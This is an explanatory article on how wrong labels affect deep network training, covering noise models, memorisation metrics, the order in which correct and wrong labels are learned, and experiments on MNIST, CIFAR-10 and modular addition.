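# How wrong labels change the training of deep networks, and whether the training process reveals them

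## Background: wrong labels and what can be recorded during training

Label noise means wrong labels in the training data of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as photographs or sentences into classes. It is common in large datasets because checking every label by hand costs too much. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) lists estimated label error rates of 38% for Clothing1M, which has about a million clothing photographs, and 20% for Food-101N, which has 310,000 food photographs.

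Deep neural networks learn by adjusting numerical weights, and they usually have enough weights to fit wrong labels individually. Fitting a wrong label that the pattern in the other data could not have predicted is called memorisation, and it lowers the network's accuracy on new inputs. Networks usually learn the pattern shared by the correct examples before they fit the errors. Researchers therefore study the training process, because a record of it might show which labels are wrong, or at least that the network has started fitting errors, when the finished network shows neither.

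### Wrong labels and missing labels

A training example pairs an input with a label. The true class is the class the input belongs to, and the given label is the one recorded in the dataset. The noise rate is the fraction of training examples for which the two differ.

Missing labels are a separate problem from wrong ones. In *A Brief Introduction to Weakly Supervised Learning*, Zhou uses "incomplete supervision" for data in which only some examples have labels, and "inaccurate supervision" for data in which some labels are wrong. An unlabelled photograph of a cat gives the network no target class, whereas one labelled "dog" trains it towards the wrong class. In "partial label learning", each example has a set of candidate labels, one of them true, although the name suggests that only some examples have labels. *Imprecise Label Learning* (2023) uses the term in this sense, as the field generally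 does.

### Kinds of error

Researchers describe label errors with a transition matrix T, whose entry T<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that an example of true class i receives the label j. Most experiments add errors to a clean dataset in one of two ways. With symmetric noise, an example keeps its true label with probability 1 − ε and takes each of the other labels with probability ε/(K − 1), where K is the number of classes and ε is the noise rate. With pair-flip noise, all the mislabeled examples of a class get the same wrong label, which imitates annotators who confuse two very similar classes.

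Pair-flip noise is harder than symmetric noise at similar rates, because the true label has a smaller lead over the most common wrong label. With five classes and 50% symmetric noise, half of the images in a class keep the true label and each wrong label gets 12.5%, a lead of 37.5 points. With 45% pair-flip noise, the split is 55 to 45, a lead of 10 points. *SIGUA* (2018) uses these two leads to explain the difference in difficulty. Above 50%, pair-flip noise puts the wrong label in the majority, and the true class can't be identified from the labels alone.

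Neither recipe takes the image into account, so a sharp photograph of a truck is as likely to receive a wrong label as a blurred one. *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) describes symmetric noise as an unlikely model of real errors, even though it is the standard baseline. Real annotators mislabel some images more often than others, which *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls instance-dependent noise.

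Wei and colleagues measured this directly by paying workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. Three workers labelled each image. About 18% of single labels were wrong. Taking the majority vote of the three lowered the error rate to 9.03%, while choosing a wrong label wherever any worker had given one raised it to 40.21%. All three workers gave the official label for the other 59.79% of the images, but they agreed with each other on 60.27%. So on about 0.5% of the images, some 240 photographs, all three agreed on a class other than the official one.

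Errors were concentrated among classes that look alike. Wei and colleagues found that annotators confused trucks and automobiles roughly 25 to 30% of the time in the noisier label sets. They also sorted the images of each class into five groups by appearance, and the pattern of errors differed between groups by more than chance would plausibly explain (p = 1.8 × 10<sup>−36</sup>). Some of the errors are debatable. In the hundred-class version of the dataset, an image of a man holding a flatfish has the official label "flatfish", but annotators tended to label it "man".

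Language models now write labels too. In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025), about half of the labels that a language model gave to SemEval, a dataset of relations between words, were wrong. The error rate varied much more from class to class than it does with planted noise at the same overall rate.

Some wrong labels are deliberate. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines label flipping as an attack in which an adversary supplies training examples with altered labels, and notes that degrading a whole model may take a large share of such examples. In a backdoor attack, which is narrower, the attacker adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels to a target class, so that the network later assigns any image with the patch to that class. Because the patch predicts the wrong label, a network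 that fits these examples has learned a rule rather than memorised them in the sense above. In a clean-label attack, the adversary alters the inputs but leaves the labels correct, so a search for wrong labels would find nothing.

### The arithmetic of noise rates

A stated noise rate can mean two things. Suppose an experimenter picks 40% of the examples in a ten-class dataset and gives each a class drawn uniformly from all ten. One draw in ten lands on the true class by luck, so only 0.4 × 9/10 = 36% of the labels end up wrong. In general, redrawing a fraction α among c classes gives a noise rate of α(c − 1)/c. If the draw leaves out the true class, the noise rate is α itself. Papers use both conventions, and *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) spells out both matrices. Here is what each recipe does to a class when the experimenter picks 40%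 of its images:

| Rule for the chosen 40% (ten classes) | Labels actually wrong | Images that keep the true label | Share of the commonest wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw from the nine wrong classes | 40% | 60% | 4.4% |
| Uniform draw from all ten classes | 36% | 64% | 4% |
| Pair-flip | 40% | 60% | 40% |

The two uniform rules set different tasks when every label is replaced. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with every label replaced. When they drew the new labels from all ten classes, test accuracy ended at 10.1%, which is chance. When they drew from the nine wrong classes, it fell to 0.5%. A label that is always wrong still carries information, since a digit labeled 7 is not a 7, and the network had learned to avoid the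 true class.

### One training step on a wrong label

For each input, a classifier network computes one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The cross-entropy loss for an example is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the given label. The loss is near zero when p is near one and grows without limit as p approaches zero.

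Training lowers the average loss by gradient descent. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and each update moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset for every update is too slow, so each update uses a small random sample, called a mini-batch. One pass through all the training data is an epoch. In a typical example from Dive into Deep Learning's *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent*, 90 epochs over 1.28 million images in mini-batches of 256 take 450,000 updates.

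The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits o is p − ỹ, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and ỹ is the given label written as a vector with a single 1. The loss is ln Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(o<sub>k</sub>) minus the logit of the given label. Differentiating the first term gives the softmax probabilities, and differentiating the second gives 1 for the given label and 0 elsewhere. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the full derivation.

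A network might assign a photograph of a cat, wrongly labeled "dog", the probabilities cat 0.7, dog 0.2 and fox 0.1. Its top prediction is correct, but its loss is −ln 0.2 = 1.61, compared with 0.36 if the label had been "cat". The gradient on the logits is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) − (0, 1, 0) = (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). The update moves against the gradient, so it lowers the cat score, raises the dog score and slightly lowers the fox score. A step of size 1 taken directly on the logits would change the probabilities to about 0.39, 0.50 and 0.10, and the network would then predict "dog". With the correct label, the gradient would have been smaller, (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and the update would have raised the cat score.

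Real updates change the weights, which all examples share, so thousands of correctly labelled cats counteract the effect of a mislabelled one. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) write each example's contribution to the weight gradient as the product of the network's Jacobian for that input (the table of how each logit responds to each weight) and p − ỹ, the predicted probabilities minus the given label. The label enters only through the second factor, where a wrong label reverses the signs of two entries, those for the true class and the wrongly assigned class.

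### Memorised, retained, or neither

For a wrongly labelled example, a network can predict the wrong label it was given, the true class, or some other class. Let W be the set of wrongly labelled training examples, and for example i let y<sub>i</sub> be the true class, ỹ<sub>i</sub> the given label and ŷ<sub>i</sub> the prediction. The memorised fraction M and the retained fraction R are

$$M=\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i\in W}\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i=\tilde y_i],\qquad R=\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i\in W}\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i=y_i],$$

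where the bracket counts 1 if the equality holds and 0 otherwise. They need not add up to 1. In the MNIST runs with 80% of labels wrong, Baygorrea and Gomes found that the share of examples in the "neither" group reached 36% around epoch 16 and shrank to 3% by epoch 200.

M can be above zero when the network has memorised nothing. Suppose 40% of the 7s carry the label 8. After one epoch the network may answer "8" for some 7s, whether or not their own labels are wrong, and some of those answers will match a wrong label by accident. The chance level of M is the value it would take if predictions did not depend on which examples had wrong labels:

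$$M_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i\in W} m_{y_i}(\tilde y_i),$$

where m<sub>y</sub>(k) is the fraction of all training examples of true class y that the network predicts as k. Baygorrea and Gomes measured it after one epoch. It was 0.006 with 40% uniform noise, 0.112 with every label wrong, and 0.194 with 40% pair-flip noise, where M itself stood at 0.210. Almost all of that apparent memorisation was coincidence. The correction (M − M<sub>chance</sub>)/(1 − M<sub>chance</sub>) brings it down to 0.02, and in those pair-flip runs it moved the epoch at which memorisation passed 10% from 1.8 to 6.9.

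Interpolation is the point at which a network fits every training label, including the wrong ones. Baygorrea and Gomes set the threshold at 99.9% accuracy on the given labels. None of their noisy runs reached it within 200 epochs under the main training set-up, although M reached 0.96 to 0.98 in the runs with 20% to 80% uniform noise.

### Why final accuracy does not identify the wrong labels

Accuracy on the training labels does not reveal wrong labels at the end of a long run. In *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026), a ResNet18 (a common image network) trained on CIFAR-10 approached 100% accuracy on the given labels at every noise rate, while its accuracy on clean test images fell as the noise rate rose. Once a network interpolates, it predicts the given label for every training example, whether that label is right or wrong.

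Test accuracy falls as label noise increases, but it is a single number computed on images outside the training set, so it cannot identify which training labels are wrong. In the MNIST runs, it ended at 85.5%, 65.9%, 43.0% and 20.0% for noise rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Many different choices of 24,000 wrong labels among 60,000 would be expected to give about 65.9%, and a poor learning rate or too little data can also lower accuracy. Test accuracy also does not measure the extent of memorisation, since M was nearly the same in all four conditions. Test labels contain mistakes too. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports an average error rate of at least 3.3% across ten datasets, although correcting the errors did not change the ranking of models on those benchmarks.

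### What a run can record

Computing M, R and the chance level requires the true classes, so only an experimenter who planted the errors or has a verified set of labels can do it. Anyone else has only the inputs, the given labels and what the network computes during training. Its predictions, gradients and weights can all be recorded, but they take very different amounts of computing resources to record.

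The MNIST network of Baygorrea and Gomes is tiny by current standards, with 669,706 weights and ten outputs. Saving the logits of all 60,000 training images after an epoch takes 2.4 megabytes at four bytes per number. Saving a checkpoint, which is a copy of all the weights, takes 2.7 megabytes. Saving a separate gradient for every image would take 161 gigabytes per epoch, or about 32 terabytes over 200 epochs. People who use per-example gradients therefore tend to keep a summary, such as the gradient's length, or only the gradient at the logits. The gradient at the logits, p − ỹ, needs no extra storage because it can be computed from the saved logits and the given label.

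The loss and the logit margin can also be computed from the logits. The margin is the score of the given label minus the highest score among the other classes, so for the mislabelled cat it is ln(0.2/0.7), or −1.25. Baygorrea and Gomes stored each image's predicted class, margin and loss at every epoch. They stored the full logits at every epoch up to the 30th and less often after that. Checkpoints are more flexible because anyone who has one can recompute any of these quantities later with another pass over the data, but they cover only the moments when they were saved.

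*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) distinguishes in-sample from out-of-sample records. In-sample records come from a network that trains on the example in question. They need only one training run, but the network may memorise the label being checked. Out-of-sample records come from cross-validation, in which the experimenter splits the data into parts and scores each part with a network that never trained on it. Cross-validation avoids this memorisation but takes several runs.

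In-sample logits are usually recorded during the training pass, while the weights are still changing, so the logits for images in different mini-batches come from slightly different networks. Baygorrea and Gomes avoided this by running the whole training set through the network again after each epoch.

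## The order in which correct and wrong labels are learned

To find out what a network learns first, researchers take a dataset whose labels they trust, corrupt some of the labels and follow the network through training. Because they know which labels they changed, they can compute the memorised and retained fractions exactly. They can also keep the images, the network and the training settings the same, so that any change in the outcome comes from the labels.

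### Fitting random labels

This line of work began when Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels, and again with the same settings but a random label for every image. A small version of the Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the training images in both cases, but its accuracy on test images was 85.75% with the true labels and 9.78% with random labels, about what guessing would give. On ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels, although the team had not tuned any settings for the task.

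The team had expected training on random labels to stall or at least slow down a lot, since there is no relation between image and label to find. The result also ruled out a common explanation of why networks do well on new images, that they can represent only fairly simple rules. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that random labels guarantee a high error on new images, so a network limited to simple rules would have had a high error on the training images too. The training error was close to zero.

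Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n examples with d input values each. In their construction, d of the weights project the inputs onto a line, where each example lands at a different point. Each example also gets its own hidden unit, with a threshold just below its point, so the unit switches on only for that example and those further along the line. The first example on the line activates one unit, whose output weight can be set to produce that example's label. The second activates two units, and the second output weight corrects the error left by the first, and so on. For the cropped CIFAR-10 images the team used, this takes about 102,000 weights, compared with 1.65 million in their small Inception network.

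Regularisation, a family of techniques that discourage complicated solutions, made little difference. With dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the larger Inception network still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels. However, a smaller network, AlexNet, failed to fit random CIFAR-10 labels when trained with weight decay. The experiment shows that networks can memorise a whole dataset, but not that they do so when the labels are correct. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence against explanations based on the architecture alone, not as evidence that networks cannot generalise.

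On random labels, the training loss barely moved for the first several passes through the data, then dropped quickly. Zhang and colleagues attribute the delay to the labels being unrelated, at the start, to anything the network computes. The network can begin to fit them only because each image keeps appearing with the same label.

They also tried intermediate cases, redrawing each label with a probability between 0 and 1. The networks fitted the training labels perfectly every time, but took longer as the probability rose, and their final test error rose steadily towards 90%. So a network can learn the remaining pattern and also fit the wrong labels. These results were measured at the end of training, though, so they don't show which the network learned first.

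### Patterns before exceptions

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, asked whether networks memorize real data by brute force, as they must with random data. In one experiment, they trained a network for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. If networks learned every example separately, all examples would be about equally hard, and the counts would differ only by chance. This was the case when the team replaced the images with random pixels. With real data, many examples were classified correctly in nearly every run, while others were almost always misclassified. One epoch was evidently enough to learn patterns that covered the easy examples.

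The main evidence on the order of learning comes from experiments by Arpit and colleagues, who replaced 20% to 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random ones and tracked accuracy on the corrupted training set and on held-out images. Held-out accuracy peaked before training accuracy became high, and then fell. They concluded that the network learns the general pattern first and fits the noise afterwards.

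A second measurement, the critical sample ratio, supported this. It is the share of held-out images for which the team found a change of at most 0.3 on the 0–255 pixel scale, far too small to see, that altered the network's prediction. The ratio is high when the boundaries between predicted classes pass close to many images, as they must if they bend around individual exceptions. It rose sharply as the networks went from fitting the real pattern to fitting the errors, and it was higher at higher noise rates.

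Arpit and colleagues partly disagreed with Zhang's team about regularisation. They found that dropout slowed the fitting of random labels while leaving accuracy on real data almost unchanged, so it affects memorisation more than ordinary learning. On MNIST, networks trained on noisy data had to be larger to reach their best held-out accuracy, but the team found no such relationship for random labels on CIFAR-10.

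Random labels on real images did not behave quite like pure noise in the 100-run experiment. Some examples were still harder than coin tossing would predict, which suggested that the network was using patterns in the images even though the labels were meaningless. Later researchers followed this up:

- *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports experiments that trained networks on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images and then retrained them on fresh images. The first stage sometimes helped the second and sometimes hurt it, and the harm came from later layers that had become too specialised.
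- Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, describe "benign memorisation", in which a network trained with altered copies of each image fits random labels perfectly and its inner layers still become better at separating the true classes.
- Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, compared what different networks had learned, and summed up the difference as "One way to Learn and N ways to Memorize".

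A network that fits every random label in its training set may still have learned something useful, but its predictions on that set no longer show what it has learned.

### Following the mislabelled examples themselves

Arpit's team inferred the order from two accuracy curves, neither of which tracked the mislabelled images separately. In 2020, Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped, and plotted its predictions for correctly and wrongly labelled images separately. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the wrongly labelled images, but later it predicted their wrong labels. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the correctly labelled examples dominating the gradients at first. *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data* (2021) repeated the experiment with 20% symmetric noise, and the network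 had memorised almost all the wrong labels by epoch 50.

The most detailed timings come from Baygorrea and Gomes, who trained the MNIST network mentioned above, with two hidden layers of 512 units, for 200 epochs. They used Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, with a constant learning rate and no dropout or weight decay. Of their 89 runs, 60 covered noise rates of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%, with ten runs at each rate and the wrong labels drawn evenly from the nine wrong classes. Another 20 runs used two other ways of corrupting every label. The remaining nine, at 40% noise, paired each of three sets of wrong labels with each of three random initialisations to separate their effects.

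The researchers wrote down ten hypotheses and the criteria for passing before running the main experiments. Five passed, four failed, and one could not be tested because no run with wrong labels reached interpolation. Most were about a new summary of the network's predictions and its uses, such as deciding when to stop training. None directly concerned whether correct labels are learned first, so the timings below, which are averages over ten runs, do not test a prediction made in advance.

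| Noise rate | Retained fraction, epoch 5 | Accuracy on given labels, epoch 5 | Best test accuracy | Epoch of best test accuracy | Epoch when memorised fraction reaches 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.963 | 79.0% | 97.3% | 5.6 | 11.0 | 18.2 | 44.2 |
| 40% | 0.957 | 59.1% | 96.5% | 4.9 | 12.0 | 20.1 | 44.5 |
| 60% | 0.938 | 39.3% | 94.8% | 4.1 | 11.8 | 20.9 | 49.8 |
| 80% | 0.828 | 20.0% | 86.3% | 3.1 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 71.8 |

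At epoch 5 the network predicted the true class for 83% to 96% of the images whose labels were wrong, and the wrong label for at most 3% of them. Its accuracy on the given labels was close to the share of labels that were correct. At 80% noise it agreed with only about one training label in five, yet it still classified most of the mislabelled digits correctly, because the true class was the most common label for each digit. At that noise level, 20% of the 7s are labelled 7 and only about 9% carry any particular wrong label.

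Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, about five to eight epochs before the memorised fraction reached 10%. By the end of training, it had barely declined with clean labels (from 98.6% to 98.5%) but had fallen from 96.5% to 65.9% with 40% noise. Since the two conditions differ only in their labels, the wrong labels caused the fall.

The noise rate had little effect on when memorisation of the wrong labels started. Their number rose from 12,000 at 20% noise to 48,000 at 80%, but the point at which 10% of them were memorised stayed between epochs 10 and 12. Going from 10% to 90% memorised took longer at higher noise, about 33 epochs at 20% and about 61 at 80%.

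After seeing their main results, Baygorrea and Gomes added 280 runs that varied the dataset, the type of noise and the training method. With uniform noise, test accuracy again peaked earlier as the noise rate rose, both on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and with every training method they tried. When they switched from Adam to stochastic gradient descent with momentum, every run reached interpolation. Clean runs got there at a median of 18 epochs and noisy runs, which also had to fit the wrong labels, at 113 to 122.

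### Three phases

An earlier paper, *Learning to Combat Noisy Labels via Classification Margins* (Lin and Bradic, 2021), divides similar curves into three phases. Lin and Bradic trained a ResNet-18 to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise and averaged ten runs. In the learning phase, up to about epoch 20, test accuracy rose and the memorised fraction fell. In the "apex" phase, from epoch 20 to 40, test accuracy stopped improving, while the memorised fraction stayed near its minimum for about ten epochs and then started to climb. In the memorisation phase, from epoch 40 to 100, the network fitted the wrong labels and test accuracy dropped to 73.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

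The apex phase corresponds to the gap in the MNIST results between the peak in test accuracy and the start of memorisation. The epoch numbers differ because MNIST digits are easier to learn. The network learned the pattern within five epochs, whereas telling cats from dogs took around twenty. Lin and Bradic also cut the learning rate at epoch 75, and the network memorised many more wrong labels straight after, so the training schedule partly shaped their last phase. Memorisation does not require this cut, though, because the main MNIST runs kept the learning rate constant and the network still memorised over 95% of the wrong labels.

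The boundaries between the phases are also less sharp than the names suggest. Lin and Bradic drew them by eye from averaged curves, and their method for removing suspect examples was not sensitive to where the boundaries fell. On the full ten-class CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, starting the removal at epoch 20, 30, 40 or 50 gave test accuracies between 88.3% and 88.6%.

### How much of the memorised fraction is chance

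With two classes, such as cats and dogs, the memorised fraction gets close to zero only if the classifier is nearly perfect. A mislabelled cat can only be labelled "dog", so every ordinary mistake on it counts as memorisation. The minimum that Lin and Bradic saw around epoch 20 therefore probably includes many ordinary mistakes.

The chance correction described above deals with this, and Baygorrea and Gomes show how much it changes the timings. For uniform noise at rates from 20% to 80%, it moved the 10% mark by at most 1.6 epochs. The effect was larger for pair-flip noise. As the pair-flip rate rose from 10% to 40%, the uncorrected 10% mark fell from epoch 9.2 to epoch 1.8, which made memorisation look almost immediate under heavier noise. After correction, the range was epoch 9.7 to 6.9. The correction also moved the halfway mark at 40% pair-flip noise from epoch 12.2 to 17.4.

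It remains unclear whether heavy pair-flip noise makes memorisation happen earlier. Baygorrea and Gomes also measured how much information the predictions give about the given labels beyond what the true classes already provide. The expected value of this measure is zero when the network has memorised nothing. It reached 10% of the available information between epochs 11.0 and 11.4 at every pair-flip rate. These epochs are not directly comparable with those at which the network had memorised 10% of the examples, because the two percentages measure different quantities.

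A stricter definition of memorisation, which Wei, Zhang and colleagues' survey credits to Vitaly Feldman, avoids the problem in principle. It is the probability that a network predicts an example's given label after training with that example, minus the probability after training without it. The chance correction is a rough version of this at the level of classes, since it estimates how often the network would have given the wrong label anyway. Experiments on timing rarely use Feldman's definition because it requires training many networks with and without each example.

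### From planted errors to other settings

The planted errors in these experiments don't depend on the image, unlike the annotators' errors described above. If most annotators mislabel a certain kind of image in the same way, the mistake is itself a pattern, and a network could learn it early along with the correct labels. Results with pair-flip noise hint at this. At a 40% rate, the MNIST network began by predicting the next digit for part of each class, whether or not the individual image was mislabelled. The evidence for a clean separation between early learning and later memorisation is therefore strongest for randomly scattered errors, and Baygorrea and Gomes limit their conclusions to synthetic noise, one architecture and two small datasets.

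All of these runs also pass over the data many times. The MNIST network had seen each wrong label about ten times before it had memorised a tenth of them, and Zhang and colleagues' networks needed several passes before the loss on random labels began to fall. A model that sees most of its data only once has no later epochs for the second stage, so we can't use the epoch counts above to predict what it does with a wrong label. The largest network in these experiments is an Inception model trained on ImageNet, but Zhang's team randomised all the labels, so that run can't show whether the network learns correct labels before wrong ones.

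### When every label is wrong

Correct labels can be learned before wrong ones only if the training set contains some correct labels. When every label is wrong, a network still learns to avoid the true class, as described above, rather than only memorising the labels.

When each label is drawn at random from the nine wrong digits, the best general rule for a picture of a 7 is to give 7 a probability of zero and each other digit a probability of 1/9. Ruling out the true class in this way still gives information about it, equal to 0.046 on a scale where 1 means full knowledge of the class. Baygorrea and Gomes measured 0.040 on test images. When they drew labels from all ten classes, or shuffled the existing labels among the images, they measured 0.002.

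The always-wrong labels were also easier to memorise. By epoch 200 the network had fitted 96% of them, compared with 86% of labels drawn from all ten classes and 88% of shuffled labels. After the chance correction, memorisation reached the halfway mark at epoch 23.1 for always-wrong labels and at epoch 39.2 for labels drawn from all ten classes. Always-wrong labels gave a similar result on Fashion-MNIST, with a test accuracy of 1.6%. Zhang's team drew labels from all the classes, so their networks were trained on labels with no pattern to learn.

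## What makes memorisation faster, slower or absent

Most of the networks described so far trained on small batches, minimised cross-entropy, and had little in their set-up to stop them from fitting every label. Other set-ups change when a network starts to fit the wrong labels, how long it takes to fit them, and whether it fits them all. In one unusual case, a network fits the wrong labels before the correct ones.

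### Noise rate and pattern

In the MNIST runs of Baygorrea and Gomes, a higher noise rate made memorisation slower to finish but hardly changed when it started. Memorisation can also stall before it is complete. On Fashion-MNIST with 80% noise, only one run in ten had memorised 90% of the wrong labels by epoch 200. On MNIST at the same rate, doubling training to 400 epochs raised the fraction of wrong labels memorised only from 0.962 to 0.975.

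After correction for chance, the pattern of the errors made little difference to how fast the network memorised them. With 20% of labels wrong, the network was halfway through memorising them at epoch 18.3 for pair-flip noise and 18.5 for uniform noise. With 40% wrong, it reached that point at epochs 17.4 and 20.2 respectively.

### Using the whole dataset for every update

Ordinary training uses a small sample of the data for each update. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, instead used the whole training set for every update (full-batch training) and found that the network fitted wrong labels sooner than correct ones.

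Liu and Lu used modular addition as their task. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and has to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 12,769 sums and 113 possible answers (classes). Liu and Lu trained on half of the sums, kept 20% for validation and 30% for testing, and replaced the answers in a chosen share of the training sums with wrong ones picked at random. This task has an advantage over photographs because the rule is known exactly. A network that answers unseen sums correctly has learned the rule, since the inputs have no superficial similarities to rely on.

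The networks had one hidden layer of 17 to 4,097 units. They trained for 200,000 epochs of one update each, using AdamW, a version of Adam that adds weight decay. Accuracy on the wrong labels rose before accuracy on the correct ones in both small and large networks. The same happened with three other optimisers, although the gap was not large. The gap was wider when fewer labels were wrong.

This reversal makes sense because the network had not yet learned the rule. It quickly reached 100% accuracy on the training sums, but its accuracy on unseen sums rose only much later, a delay that researchers call grokking. Early in training, it was probably memorising correct and wrong answers alike. Networks trained on photographs fit correct labels sooner because they quickly learn a pattern those labels follow, but this network had not yet learned such a pattern.

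That doesn't explain why the wrong labels came first. Liu and Lu's explanation starts from the gradient. Let g<sub>c</sub> be the summed gradient of the loss on the N<sub>c</sub> correctly labelled examples, and g<sub>n</sub> the same for the N<sub>n</sub> wrongly labelled ones. A full-batch update moves the weights against g<sub>c</sub> + g<sub>n</sub>. For a small step, the average fall in loss per example in each group is proportional to

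$$s_c=\frac{g_c\cdot(g_c+g_n)}{N_c},\qquad s_n=\frac{g_n\cdot(g_c+g_n)}{N_n}.$$

Liu and Lu found that the two gradients partly opposed each other at the start of training, but that s<sub>c</sub> and s<sub>n</sub> were both positive, so each update still lowered the loss on both groups. Because the wrongly labelled group is small, a modest reduction in its total loss can be a large reduction per example. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 95 correct labels and 5 wrong ones. If an update lowers the total loss by 180 units on the correctly labelled group and 20 on the wrongly labelled group, the loss falls by about 1.9 units per correct label and 4 per wrong one.

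However, a smaller group also has a smaller total gradient, so small size alone is not enough to give the wrong labels an advantage. The formulas describe this advantage but do not prove that it must arise.

Liu and Lu argue that the early lead of wrong labels depends on batch size. In full-batch training, every wrong label contributes to every update, so the updates repeatedly push the network to fit the same wrong labels. In small-batch training, each batch contains different wrong labels, and an update that helps the network fit those in one batch usually does little for those in the next, so the early lead should shrink or disappear. This fits the mini-batch experiments on images, where networks learned the correct labels first, but Liu and Lu offer it as an argument, not as the result of a small-batch experiment.

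They also reported the effect on MNIST, using a network with two hidden layers and full-batch training. With 5% of labels wrong, the network predicted the given label for 10.9% of the mislabelled images and 2.9% of the correctly labelled ones after the first update. After the second update, it did so for 6.5% of the mislabelled images and 46.3% of the correctly labelled ones. The results were almost the same with 20% of labels wrong.

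Chance accounts for these MNIST figures. The first update made the network worse than guessing, with only 2.9% of images right and 97.1% wrong. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, each mistaken prediction has a one-in-nine chance of matching the wrong label. That predicts 10.8%, and Liu and Lu measured 10.9%. The same calculation for the second update predicts 6.0%, against a measured 6.5%, and the results at 20% noise agree even more closely. The MNIST network therefore shows no sign of having memorised anything.

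Modular addition doesn't have this problem, because with 112 possible wrong answers, chance matches stay below 1%. The evidence that networks can memorise wrong labels first is therefore good for this arithmetic task but doesn't extend to images.

### A learned rule hidden by wrong labels

Liu and Lu's networks often did badly on unseen sums when most labels were wrong. Liu and Lu wanted to know whether such a network had failed to learn the rule, or had learned it and then fitted the wrong labels, which masked it.

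Each hidden unit has one weight for every possible first number, one for every second number and one for every answer. In trained networks, these weights rise and fall in waves as the number increases. The reason is that waves can do modular addition. For a network whose units square their input, an exact solution has the weights

$$u_a=\lambda\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi\omega a}{113}+\varphi_a\right),\quad v_b=\lambda\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi\omega b}{113}+\varphi_b\right),\quad w_c=\lambda\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi\omega c}{113}+\varphi_c\right),$$

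where ω is the unit's frequency, λ is a scale, and the phases satisfy φ<sub>a</sub> + φ<sub>b</sub> = φ<sub>c</sub>. Squaring u<sub>a</sub> + v<sub>b</sub> produces the product of two cosines, which contains a wave in a + b. Multiplying that by w<sub>c</sub> gives a term proportional to cos(2πω(a + b − c)/113), which is largest when c is the correct answer. Different units use different frequencies. Their waves all peak together at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

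Liu and Lu mostly used the more common ReLU unit, which passes on positive inputs and outputs zero otherwise. Nobody has an exact solution for that case, but the strongest wave in each trained unit followed nearly the same phase rule. This suggested a way to separate the rule from the memorised errors:

1. Find the strongest frequency in each unit's output weights.
2. Keep only that frequency in all three sets of the unit's weights.
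3. Test the network made of these single waves, and separately the network made of everything removed.

The single-wave network reached almost perfect accuracy on unseen sums even after training with 80% wrong labels. The leftover network could still reproduce many of the wrong labels but had low accuracy on unseen sums. The original network had therefore learned the rule, but the weights that fitted the wrong labels had masked it.

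A similar filter worked on a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer raised accuracy on unseen sums from 76.8% to 87.8% and cut the share of wrong labels it reproduced from 100% to 36.8%.

The method only works if the experimenter already knows that the rule consists of waves. Liu and Lu also tried a general method, which ranks units by how strongly they can affect the output and drops the weaker ones, but it helped much less. The rule seems to be spread over many units that also store wrong labels, so removing whole units can't separate the rule from the wrong labels.

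### Network size and double descent

Larger networks memorise faster. Liu and Lu found this with Adam, AdamW and the newer optimiser Muon. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, found something similar when they trained fully connected networks with two, four and six hidden layers on CIFAR-10 with 30% symmetric noise. The two larger networks began fitting wrong labels after about 100 epochs, and their loss on those labels fell steeply from around epoch 1,000. The smallest began after about 300 epochs, and its loss fell steeply around epoch 30,000. All three eventually fitted the wrong labels about equally well. The epoch counts are so high partly because the learning rate was very low.

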